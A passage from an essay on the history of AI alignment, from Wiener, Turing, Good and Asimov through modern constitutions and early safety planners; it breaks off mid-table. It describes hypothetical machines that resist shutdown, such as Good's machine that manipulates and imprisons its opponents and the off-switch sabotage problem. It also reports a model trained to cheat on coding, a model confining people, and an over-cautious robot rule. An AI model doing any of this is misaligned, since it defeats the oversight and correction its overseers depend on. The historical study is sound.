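Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up features of the resulting position, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, with each feature *f* multiplied by a fixed weight *w*. It plays the move with the highest score, *w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …*. A learning program also stops from time to time to review its past games, looks for the weights that best separate its wins from its losses, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to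 20 hours of this, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had written the method for finding the weights but had not chosen them, and so could no longer follow many of the steps behind a move.

Wiener then imagined the same method in charge of nuclear weapons. The machine couldn't be trained on real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be dead before there were enough examples, so its builders would have to use a war game with rules for victory. If those rules differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

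### How close is this to alignment as taught today?

Wiener's concern about the purpose put into the machine is close to what today's courses teach. In his best-known sentence, he warns that when we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, "we had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one we really desire. His war machine and his bottle factory are both cases of specification gaming, like the cleaning robot that covers its camera. The factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Today's courses add a failure that Wiener did not discuss, in which training leaves a system with a different goal from the one its designers scored.

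Wiener put more weight on speed than most teachers do now. He compared people to a driver who sees the wall too late to brake. The machine need not be more intelligent than its operator, only faster. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine, but they might do so long after it had finished. The modern problem of scalable oversight is partly about time, but it also covers answers that a person could not judge however long they had.

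The accounts differ most over why people fail to intervene. Wiener compared the operator of a machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but falls over because he can no longer sense his body's position. The operator may have a working off switch but lack the information to know when to use it. This argument gives the machine no reason to stop people from using the switch. Omohundro and Bostrom later supplied one with their argument about self-preservation.

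Wiener came closer to that idea when he wrote about slavery. He argued that owners want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters, and he feared that machines would do the same as they improved. But he did not explain how a machine built to make bottles would come to dominate anyone.

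Wiener did state the problem of the wrong purpose, so crediting him with it doesn't repeat Newton's mistake about Galileo. He also asked a wider question, typical of a control engineer, about how two partners can work together when one acts much faster than the other. He applied this question to science, where the individual is the fast partner in a process for which fifty years are like a day. Wiener doubted that rushing to use each new power was always for the best.

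Most of this is lost when Wiener is quoted. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell opened their 2016 paper *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with his sentence, but put an ellipsis where he had explained that people would be unable to interfere because the action is too fast and irrevocable for us to have the data to intervene. Shortened, the warning fits any powerful system with a wrong objective, which was their subject. The quotation also leaves out the labour question and the arms race, although an author who wanted to enlist Wiener for the study of AI's present social effects could quote those parts just as selectively.

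### The programmer replies

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the checkers program that impressed Wiener. He replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Introductions that quote Wiener seldom mention the reply, even though Samuel knew the evidence best.

In the passages that Today in Science History reproduces, Samuel insisted that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and produces only what people have put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. He wrote that to believe otherwise is to believe in magic or to think that human will is an illusion.

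Samuel was right that learning is not magic, since his program found its weights by following instructions. But most of Wiener's examples don't need a machine with a will, and the bottle factory goes wrong because it does what its owner instructed. Samuel's reply is a stronger objection to the passages on slavery and domination, where Wiener did write as if machines might acquire purposes of their own. Even there, his remark about subsidiary intentions concedes more than he may have noticed, because Omohundro's argument about self-preservation concerns such an intention, one that follows from the programmer's goal although the programmer never wanted it.

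Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented on a calmer paper that Wiener had written in 1952. Wiener had argued there that the dangers of machines came from our own stupidities, embodied in the machine, and not from an independent will. Samuel found the paper level-headed on the whole, but he thought this view had made Wiener complacent, and added that Wiener could not have foreseen how far computers would develop. Samuel wrote that Wiener in later years had "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that these fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. That verdict was early, because although computers had done a great deal of good by 1981, nobody had yet built the kind of machine that Wiener feared most.

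### Turing's talks of 1951

Later writers have drawn warnings from two talks Turing gave in 1951. In "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC broadcast in May, he said that machines might come to think more intelligently than people. Even if we kept them subservient, say by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He called the danger remote, though "not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

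In the other talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that we would have to expect them to take control at some stage. Quotations often join these two remarks with an ellipsis, omitting his point that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Just before these remarks, he had teased intellectuals who feared for their jobs, assuring them that they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. He ended by mentioning *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872.

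It is hard to tell how serious Turing was. Jack Copeland, who edited his writings, dismissed the vision as "comic-strip stuff". The talk can also plausibly be read as satire of people who owe their status to being clever. Either way, Turing was concerned with who would be in charge and how people would feel about it. He did not ask what goals the machines would have or how anyone might choose them, so these talks anticipate the fear of a takeover but not the alignment problem.

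### Good's machine and its condition

Good was a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

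Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it is nearly circular, because such a machine would already be largely under control. He did not dwell on it. He opened the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. Most of the rest of the abstract outlines a theory of how to build one, based on the idea that groups of brain cells work together in "subassemblies". He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

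According to an extract published by Gizmodo, people who quote Good almost always drop both his opening sentence about survival and the condition about docility. This overstates how often the condition is dropped, since Bostrom and Burden and colleagues all print it in full. Still, leaving out the opening sentence makes Good sound mainly worried, while leaving out the condition makes him sound as if he had no worries at all.

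Good's less famous writings are closer to alignment. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had already described the intelligence explosion and said it could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he explained why switching off the power might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed and eventually imprisoned. Unlike the machine in Wiener's article, this one acts to keep people from intervening. Good concluded that we must watch its "motivation" as we watch that of politicians. He also called for an association to study the question, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards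 thoroughly by 1980.

### Who read whom

Good influenced the modern field mainly through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Burden and colleagues note that Vinge's 1993 essay on the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence makes the future unpredictable, draws heavily on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky has said that he found his life's work when he read a page of Vinge. That is a founder's recollection, and the page describes Vinge's difficulty in imagining minds greater than ours and doesn't mention Good. Firmer evidence comes from 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited Yudkowsky and 33 others to comment on the 1993 essay. A disagreement with another commentator led Yudkowsky to begin the text that grew into his first long account of friendly superintelligence.

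Later the debt to Good became explicit. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with his 1965 proposal and defines their institute's purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that Good might have been the first to set out the essentials of the scenario. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in 2011, recalls that Good's paragraph convinced him before he had heard of the singularity. Good is therefore an ancestor of the field, at least for the idea of an intelligence explosion.

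The same evidence does not cover Good's remarks on giving machines the right aim. Muehlhauser lists Good's papers of 1959, 1970 and 1982 among the many relevant works that Yudkowsky could have cited in his 2001 treatise on Friendly AI. In 2006 Yudkowsky still wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite" on the subject. He may have picked up some of Good's points from mailing lists without knowing whose they were. More probably he reached them himself, since someone who takes the intelligence explosion seriously will soon see the need for a friendly goal.

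Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), tried to trace such ideas in a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. It runs from Butler in 1863 to Vinge in 1993 and includes Turing's 1951 talk and works by Good from 1959 to 1982. A reader, Wei Dai, doubted that the work was worth the time. Muehlhauser answered that history can reduce hero worship and show how often people reach the same conclusion independently. He added that he had hoped to find a good idea that was new to him, but had not.

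Turing's influence on AI as a whole is beyond dispute, but on present evidence alignment researchers found his remarks about machines taking control only after their field already existed. Good knew him well and may have talked with him about machines that outstrip their makers, but this is a guess based on their friendship. Russell quotes Turing's 1951 warnings in *Human Compatible* (2019), which appeared long after the field had formed.

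Muehlhauser's timeline has no entry for Wiener. When a member of the online community around Yudkowsky later came across Wiener's 1960 article, he presented its overlap with the community's ideas as a striking discovery, which suggests that few people there had been reading Wiener. Freethink says Wiener's concerns have "no doubt influenced" today's warnings, but names nobody who took them from him.

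The founding of AI may be one reason for the gap. John McCarthy said he coined the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics. In a remark Markoff quotes in *Second Thoughts on Autonomy*, McCarthy said he wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener "as a guru" or to argue with him. Students who entered the field under the new name had less reason to read the old books.

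Russell did the most to revive interest in Wiener. After the 2016 paper, he gave the story a central place in *Human Compatible*, where Wiener watches Samuel's program outplay its creator and sees what could go wrong. Russell equates "the purpose put into the machine" with the fixed objective that AI researchers normally give their systems, and compares the danger to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. But Russell had already proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, when he was interested in explaining how animals and people act. The 2016 paper builds on this method, which infers goals from behaviour. The citation to Wiener gave a distinguished forerunner to research that was already under way.

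Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a history for general readers, also quotes Wiener. It starts earlier, with Walter Pitts, who helped devise the first mathematical model of a neural network and later worked with Wiener at MIT. Because the book places the subject's beginnings among the cyberneticists, readers could infer an unbroken line from them to the researchers Christian interviewed. For Wiener's warning, at least, the known citations instead suggest that the field adopted it in the 2010s.

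Wiener's ideas may have reached the field by an earlier route. In a 1984 afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who spent his career at MIT, warned that servants free to choose their own means may misinterpret our goals until it is too late to turn back. He illustrated the point with the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the Monkey's Paw, which Wiener had used for the same purpose in 1960. Minsky could have taken the tales from Wiener and passed them on to Vinge's readers, but both were famous enough that he could have thought of them himself.

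## Why do so many lectures begin with Asimov's Three Laws?

Some AI courses open their one lecture on safety with a science-fiction writer, Isaac Asimov. In his story "Runaround" (1942), every robot has to follow three laws:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

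Critics of the laws usually explain why they would fail. Asimov wrote dozens of stories about the same thing.

### Robots that obey and still go wrong

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium for the equipment that keeps them alive. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) recounts that Speedy was so expensive that his makers gave extra weight to the Third Law. He ends up stumbling in circles around the selenium pool and quoting Gilbert and Sullivan.

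A robot that ranked the laws strictly would put orders before self-protection and walk to the pool whatever the danger. For Speedy, the laws work more like forces. The order pulls him toward the pool with constant strength, the danger pushes him back more strongly the closer he gets, and he circles at the distance where the two balance. One of the engineers ends the deadlock by walking into danger himself, because the First Law outweighs everything else.

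Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* says Asimov's laws did not work perfectly, "which gave him the material for his books". "Liar!" is about a robot that tells people comforting falsehoods because hurt feelings count as harm, and then learns that deception harms them too. In later novels Asimov added a "zeroth" law, which forbids harm to humanity and outranks the rest. Nautilus calls it a doomsday clause, since a robot could use it to justify atrocities for the greater good.

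### Lectures that start from the laws

Procaccia's Harvard lecture *Value Alignment* (2022) presents the laws right after the title slide. It then covers trolley problems and self-driving cars, and ends with an algorithm that allocates a food charity's donations using judgments from its staff, donors, recipients and volunteers. Tanimoto's *Robotics* (2018), a lecture for an introductory AI course at the University of Washington, follows the laws with five principles from a British research council and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Tanimoto concluded that it can help to understand systems like Asimov's, "even if nobody is enforcing them yet".

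Robotics lecturers have used Asimov's Three Laws for at least two decades. Jenkins, in *Robot Philosophy*, presented them in the second lecture of a 2004 course at Brown as one idea for making a robot behave well. In 2025, Hanna brought them up in *Social Impacts*, near the start of the last lecture of a Wisconsin robotics course.

Procaccia, Tanimoto and Hanna each had a single lecture for the subject in a course about something else, and three short, famous rules are a quick way to introduce it. Lecturers may also want to correct the idea that Asimov has already solved the problem, which students may well share. Bartneck (2021) says in *The Laws Of Robotics*, an episode of his podcast on human-robot interaction, that journalists and policymakers often tell machine ethics researchers the same thing.

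A textbook may be another reason. In Hanna's slides, the question "What if we succeed?" comes just before the laws. The same question appears in the final chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which also discusses robots that try to prevent every possible harm. Any lecturer who prepares a safety lecture from that chapter will come across the same material.

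A course devoted to safety has less need to open with Asimov's laws, since its students chose the subject and have a whole term for it. The March and early April sessions of one such course, *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety*, cover uncertainty, alignment, risk and anomaly detection, with no session on Asimov. But a schedule would not show a remark made in the first week, and one course cannot establish a pattern. A handful of lectures that use the laws also cannot show how many leave them out. To find that out, someone would have to list courses first and then count.

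Yudkowsky also began with Asimov in a May 2016 talk at Stanford, published as *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start*. He said that Asimov had taken the "classic initial stab" at the theory of advanced AIs that make good decisions in pursuit of whatever goals they have. This treats Asimov as an early researcher on today's problem, much as Newton did with Galileo. But Asimov was looking for plots, and laws that worked would have left him with little to write about. Princeton University's 2026 presentation *An Asimov Box for Safeguarding Robots* more accurately calls the laws primarily a literary device.

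### Did anyone in 1956 plan to program the laws?

Blank (2026), in *The Three Laws of AI*, makes a stronger historical claim. He gave this lecture in January 2026 in MIT's introductory course on deep learning. He too introduces the laws as literature, but then says that they were very influential in AI early on. According to his next slide, people in 1956 imagined that they might "somehow" write code containing the meaning of the laws. He illustrates the idea with two lines:

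`if not causes_harm_to_humans(action):`
`    execute(action)`

After a few decades, he says, it became clear that this would not work.

Blank cites no source for the claim and names nobody who had such a plan. He also dates the term "AI" to 1956, so the year may simply stand for the beginning of the field. The early writers on machine control offer him little support. Good hoped for machines that would serve human beings but proposed no such test, and Samuel denied that machines have a will. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni did try to formalize a First Law, but not until 1994. Blank's account is a plausible guess about what early researchers thought, though a program, memo or letter from the 1950s could still prove him right.

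The two lines of code also leave out half of the First Law. They can stop a harmful action but can't make the robot step in to help someone, because they check one proposed action at a time and don't check what will happen if the robot does nothing.

Procaccia's lecture includes a 2014 experiment in which Winfield and colleagues programmed something like the First Law for a very small world with a robot, a "human" and a hole that only the robot could sense. The robot simulated the result of each action it could take. If the human was equally safe in every case, the robot could carry on as normal. Otherwise, it had to choose the action that left the human safest. Engineers can therefore code something like the First Law when the only harm is falling into a hole, but when two humans are in danger, the rule gives the robot no way to choose whom to save.

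Blank moves quickly from 1956 to the deep learning of the 2010s. He tells students that they owe a great deal to people they have never heard of, but his slides do not name these people or mention any safety research between Asimov and the official guidelines of recent years. In the second half of the lecture, students try out a platform for testing language models, and Blank offers new "laws" for developers: keep logs and inspect them for failures, build up a set of tests, run them often and publish the results. His top rule is not to deploy a system whose safety and security nobody can guarantee. The story about 1956 suits this lesson well because it presents testing as a replacement for an older habit of writing rules.

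### What is wrong with the laws

Nobody has a definition of "harm" that settles the hard cases. Frank Pasquale, in Brooklyn Law School's *The New Laws*, asks whether Asimov's laws would allow self-driving cars, which could prevent many thousands of deaths a year but put hundreds of thousands of drivers out of work. The First Law can also conflict with itself, since a robot surgeon injures the patient by cutting and lets the patient come to harm by refusing to cut. The FAQ answer *Why can't we just use Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics?* adds that any such list will almost certainly miss situations its writers did not think of.

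The clause about inaction causes the most trouble. A robot that ranks the laws strictly considers only the actions least likely to result in somebody coming to harm, and uses its orders only to choose among them. But two real actions almost never carry exactly the same risk, so there is almost always just one action left and the orders make no difference. Yudkowsky credits Norvig with the observation that the other laws therefore don't matter. The textbook's example is a robot that prevents people from crossing the street because the chance of harm is never zero.

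Yudkowsky's basic reason for rejecting the laws is that they are "not a utility function", which would give every outcome a score. He imagines someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. This person will keep paying for rides around the same three cities. An agent that never wastes its resources in such ways will behave as if it had a utility function.

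That example does not count against the laws as Asimov printed them, because a strict ranking cannot produce circular preferences. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. But the ranking sets no rate for trading obedience against safety, so the robot would abandon any order, however important, to reduce the risk to someone by one in a trillion. Yudkowsky illustrates this problem better with a hospital administrator who has a limited budget. To save as many lives as possible, the administrator has to act as if there were a consistent price for saving one. Yudkowsky's complaint is fair if he means that the laws forbid every trade-off, but it does not show that they are incoherent. Speedy, who weighs danger against orders, comes closer to having a utility function than a robot that follows the printed text.

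Yudkowsky then showed how hard it is to write a good utility function, even for a trivial job. In Disney's *Fantasia*, an enchanted broom has to fill a cauldron. If the broom scores 1 when the cauldron is full and 0 when it isn't, it never stops pouring, just as the paperclip machine never stops counting. Designers could subtract a penalty for every other change to the world, but such a machine might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died anyway, to keep the death statistics the same.

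An off switch is no easier. Suppose the machine's score is *U*<sub>normal</sub>, for filling the cauldron, while the button is off, and *U*<sub>suspend</sub>, for shutting down safely, once somebody presses it. If the machine expects a higher score from shutting down, it will try to get the button pressed. If it expects a lower one, it will try to prevent this. To balance the two, researchers added a correction to the shutdown score:

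θ = max E[*U*<sub>normal</sub>] − max E[*U*<sub>suspend</sub>]

E is the expected value, and each maximum is the best the machine could achieve under that score. If the machine disconnects the button, the best shutdown score it can expect falls, but θ rises by the same amount, so the machine loses nothing by the sabotage. In 2016 Yudkowsky described this as an open problem, and as the point humanity had reached on the way to "whatever replaces Asimov Laws".

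### How much of this applies to language models?

Roboticists said in 2009 that they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws are in English, and asked, "how the heck do you program that?" *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes this remark and points out that a developer can now put the laws into a language model's instructions.

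A team at Google DeepMind described situations to a model, sometimes with a picture, and asked whether a given instruction would violate Asimov's laws. They compared its answers with people's views on whether the instruction was undesirable. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, matched people's views 85.1 per cent of the time with the laws, and 83.6 per cent when asked directly, without any rules, whether the instruction was undesirable. On a smaller set of questions based on hospital injury reports, the laws made GPT-4 Turbo slightly more accurate and Gemini slightly less. The models had little trouble with the word "harm", but the laws made little difference to their accuracy.

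*Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026) reports a similar result from training. Kolář trained a small language model to cheat at coding tasks, which tends to make a model behave badly in other ways. A frozen copy of the model checked answers against a version of the Three Laws, and the training steered the model away from answers that failed. A larger model then scored its alignment, which averaged 91, compared with 85 without the check. But when Kolář replaced the laws with "what would Jesus do?", or with the standard of a law-abiding, reasonable person, the results hardly changed. This was one small model in one kind of experiment, but it suggests that the benefit came from asking an ethical question at all, and that Asimov's wording contributed very little.

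The wording of the rules matters more when the model's judgment is bad. In another test, Sermanet and colleagues told Gemini to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to follow the rules it was given strictly. Its agreement with people fell to 65.1 per cent under the Three Laws, but only to 80.9 per cent under a set of 128 much more detailed rules. A rule against harm depends on the reader's idea of harm, while even a malicious reader would understand a rule against leaving a fenced area the same way a kind one would.

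Ambiguity also causes trouble for a model that is trying to avoid harm. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a single conversation, designed to provoke a conflict, in which GPT-4 was asked to run an elevator under the Three Laws during a deadly epidemic. The government had ordered everyone to stay where they were, but a couple who seemed not to know this wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and locked them in for their own safety. It later let them out, reasoning that holding them longer might do more harm than good. The episode resembles an Asimov plot. GPT-4 understood the wording of the First Law but still had to decide which harm counted more.

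Norvig's objection is somewhat weaker than it used to be. It assumes a machine that calculates the probability of harm and minimises it above all else. A language model learns roughly which risks people ignore from human writing, and would not normally stop anyone from crossing a street. It can still be far too careful. When Sermanet and colleagues gave a model a list of rules and a live camera feed, it objected to cutting a banana because the banana was fragile.

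Asimov's robots had to obey the laws, but a language model may not keep to its rules, a further weakness that the usual criticism of the laws leaves out. Blank discusses a young Californian who died of a drug overdose in 2025. ChatGPT had told him firmly that it was unsafe to combine a high dose of a sedative with cannabis, but when he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it gave him specific advice on how to do it. According to Blank, it isn't clear what failed, although OpenAI had acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over a long conversation.

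### From laws to constitutions

Asimov's defenders could reply that developers now train models on written principles, much as he imagined. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and a new one in 2026, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) cites both. He et al. explain the company's original method, Constitutional AI. A model answers a harmful request, a copy of it criticises the answer using one randomly chosen principle, and the model revises the answer. After several rounds, developers train a new model on the revisions. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the same kind of principle, and developers use its choices for reinforcement learning instead of the human comparisons used in RLHF.

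The principles in the original list have no fixed order of importance. One is to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Each criticism uses a single principle, so the training never requires a ranking like the one Asimov's robots follow, and no principle can override all the others as the First Law does. But the method has no rule for which principle should take priority when two conflict. In a later experiment, around 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

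He and colleagues think courts have better ways of handling such problems, including precedent, appeals and agreed methods of interpretation. They tested two substitutes for these methods on 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Rewriting the ambiguous rules and telling a panel of models how to interpret them each made the models agree more often on whether a response complied. Agreement makes the training more consistent, but the models could still agree on a bad interpretation.

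Sermanet and colleagues build their robot constitutions from the bottom up. They start with an ordinary photograph of a home or office and have one model suggest something dangerous to add, such as a chainsaw on a table. A second model adds it to the picture. The first model then writes instructions that a robot might receive in that scene, along with rules to prevent accidents, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. The researchers combine thousands of these rules into a constitution, which people can read and edit before a robot uses it.

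A model also looked for cases that break a rule and then amended the rule. For the First Law it found the case of a robot surgeon, and it changed the law to allow for minimising harm. After ten rounds of amendment, the Three Laws' agreement with people, averaged over the normal test and the one with reversed values, fell from 75.1 per cent to 67.7 per cent. "Minimise harm" leaves more to the reader's judgment than "do not injure", which may explain part of the drop. The same process helped many other constitutions. The best constitution scored 84.3 per cent, but few people would read all of it, because it ran to about 298,000 characters, against 370 for the Three Laws.

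### New laws, mostly for people

Writers keep proposing replacements for the Three Laws, many of them meant for people instead of robots. Robin Murphy and David Woods, cited in Nautilus, argued in 2009 that responsibility lies with the humans who design and deploy the machines. In 2019 Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, marked Asimov's birthday with four new laws of robotics "directed at the humans". Pasquale's four laws are for the people who build robots. Laws for people avoid the problem of getting a machine to understand a law, but engineers who accept them still have to find a way to make the machine safe.

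*Vindicating the Three Laws of Robotics* (2025) keeps the laws for robots and attributes their failures to vague language. It rewrites them with explicit definitions, measurable quantities and logical formulas, and adds ideas such as consent. Consent would help the robot surgeon if the patient is awake to give it. A definition of harm could also settle Pasquale's question about self-driving cars, but whoever wrote it would have to decide whether a lost job counts. Open Forum's *Could Asimov's laws avoid an AI Chernobyl?* (2026) proposes that a group of countries adopt commands like Asimov's by treaty, which would require their governments to agree first on what counts as harm.

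## What engineering work before 2010 do the origin stories leave out?

Long before 2010, computer scientists and engineers published methods for keeping AI systems from doing harm, but the usual origin stories seldom include them. Some of this work began with the laws Asimov invented for his plots.

### A planner with two constraints

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington tried to give software something like the First Law. They imagined a software robot, or "softbot", whose user orders it to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. They subtitled the paper "a call to arms" and argued that nobody should release autonomous agents into the real world without a credible and computationally tractable way to make them obey the First Law.

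They defined two constraints for a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that will reach a goal. They did not try to define harm in general. In their constraints, *W*₀ is the state of the world at the start, *Wⱼ* is the state after the *j*th action, and *Wₙ* is the final state.

- `dont-disturb(C)`: if *C* is true in *W*₀, it must also be true in every *Wⱼ*.
- `restore(C)`: if *C* is true in *W*₀, it must be true again in *Wₙ*, unless the goal itself requires *C* to be false.

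To protect documents, the user could write `dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`, where ∨ means "or". Anything that is on the backup tape or is still a file must remain at least one of the two. Suppose `paper.tex` exists but is not on tape, and the planner considers deleting it. Before adding any action to the plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. Deletion would make the second half of this constraint false, and the first half is false because the file is not on tape, so the deletion would do harm. The planner then has four options.

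1. Disavow: accept the action because the bad effect was already true at the start. That fails here, since the file exists.
2. Confront: if the effect occurs only in some circumstances, make sure they don't arise. Deletion always deletes, so this fails as well.
3. Evade: make the harmful condition false, in this case by copying the file to tape first.
4. Refuse: drop the action and look for another way to free the space.

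The softbot therefore backs up the paper and then deletes it, or finds something else to delete. If it can free the space only by destroying documents, it disobeys the order.

`restore` is weaker than `dont-disturb`. An agent that has to search old mail may uncompress the files as long as it compresses them again afterwards, and if it can't do both, it follows the order anyway. Weld and Etzioni ranked safety above orders and orders above tidiness. Their ranking avoids the worst problem with Asimov's because it has no clause about inaction. An agent that does nothing satisfies every `dont-disturb` constraint, so no two of them can conflict. They considered agents that would also stop people from harming themselves, but guessed that users would find this extremely annoying. Such an agent might also neglect its work to look for dangers it could prevent.

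### The same problem in 2016

In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues wanted a robot to leave the vase standing without anyone having to list every object it might break. Weld and Etzioni's planner requires the user to write that list. It enforces the listed constraints with little computation, but it can't infer which others a sensible person would have added. Weld and Etzioni left that harder half of the problem open.

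Both papers also discuss the difficulty of measuring change from the initial state. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s*₀) between the present state of the world and the initial one, but objected that the robot would then resist every change, including changes made by other people. Weld and Etzioni also measured from the initial state, but avoided this problem by assuming that the agent knows everything relevant and is the only cause of change. They met the same problem when they considered an agent that tidies up after others, since it might undo work that somebody was still doing. Amodei and colleagues went further by suggesting a comparison with what would have happened if the robot had stood still. They also pointed out that standing still is not always harmless, for instance while carrying a heavy box.

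The wording of `restore` is also relevant to Yudkowsky's example of a machine that cures a patient and then lets the patient die to keep the death statistics unchanged. The definition exempts only changes that the goal logically requires. An order to remove a tumour does not logically require the patient to survive, even though survival normally follows from a cure, so an agent told to restore the statistics would have no exemption for the extra survivor. This hardly matters when the agent restores only what is on a list, because nobody would list death statistics, but it matters a great deal once designers replace the list with a penalty on change in general.

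Amodei and colleagues mention the 1994 paper near the end, among related efforts, describing it as a proposal to formalise Asimov's First Law, mainly for classical planning. But in their section on side effects, they credit Stuart Armstrong's informal discussion of "low impact agents" from 2012. A reader would learn that somebody had called for work on safety in the 1990s, but not that the same people had already written down a constraint against side effects.

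### Checking an agent again after it learns

Weld and Etzioni's planner did not learn. Diana Gordon, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, took up their call for agents that do. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) wrote that agents need to change their plans because designers can't foresee every situation, but that each change may undo what the designers had verified. She replaced the First Law with specific properties that a computer can check, such as "Never delete a user's file."

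In her system, an agent's plan is a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow has a condition that specifies which actions lead along it. In one example, a rover on another planet collects samples, a second rover carries them to a lander, and the lander transmits data to Earth. The designers might require that the second rover never hand over samples while the lander is transmitting. A program called a model checker combines the three plans and searches every reachable combination of states for a violation. If it finds one, it returns the sequence of actions that led to it, which helps in choosing a repair.

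The rovers have two states each and the lander has three, which makes only 12 combinations, but ten agents with ten states each would have ten billion. Gordon therefore focused mainly on how to recheck a plan quickly after learning, while the agents are at work. She proved that some kinds of change can never break certain kinds of property, so the agent can skip the check after making them. Removing an arrow, for example, can't break a ban like the one on handing over samples, because it creates no new sequence of actions, whereas adding an arrow can create a forbidden sequence. For changes without such a guarantee, she wrote algorithms that recheck only the affected part of the plan, and one of them ran up to half a billion times faster than standard verification.

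Pynadath and Tambe (2001) also answered the call, with a paper on Asimov's First Law subtitled "A Response to the Call to Arms". In March 2002 the AAAI, the learned society whose later panel on long-term effects appears in some chronologies, held a symposium in Palo Alto on "Safe Learning Agents". The programme (AAAI, *Safe Learning Agents*) lists ten papers, including "User-Agent Value Alignment". Four years later, Yudkowsky could still find no major works to cite on Friendly AI. He meant work on much more powerful machines, but other researchers had already used the term "value alignment", which later became part of his field's vocabulary.

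In the 2002 paper on value alignment, Shapiro and Shachter treated the user as a principal who must delegate to an agent with different values and a different understanding of the situation, and looked for conditions under which the user could trust the agent. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, an online discussion of the term's history, traces the current name to a November 2014 essay by Stuart Russell about "the value alignment problem". It counts only 18 citations of the 2002 paper and leaves open whether Russell took the phrase from it, so for now Shapiro and Shachter are precursors rather than a known source of the name.

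In *Safe and Sound* (2000), John Fox and Subrata Das discussed programs that advise doctors on treatment. A program with no bugs can still give dangerous advice about a patient whose condition its designers did not foresee. Fox and Das wanted such programs to reason about hazards while running, using general principles from cancer care, such as not making an existing hazard worse. If one drug already threatens a patient's kidneys, that principle counts against adding a second drug that does the same.

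### Average reward, worst case and acceptable risk

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, from the rewards it receives. The usual aim is to maximise the expected total

*V*<sup>π</sup>(*x*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

where *x* is the starting state and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An average can hide a small chance of disaster. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route or a long one, or stay at the depot, and earns nothing if it has an accident.

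| Choice | Reward without an accident | Chance of an accident | Average reward | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 5% | 9.5 | 0 |
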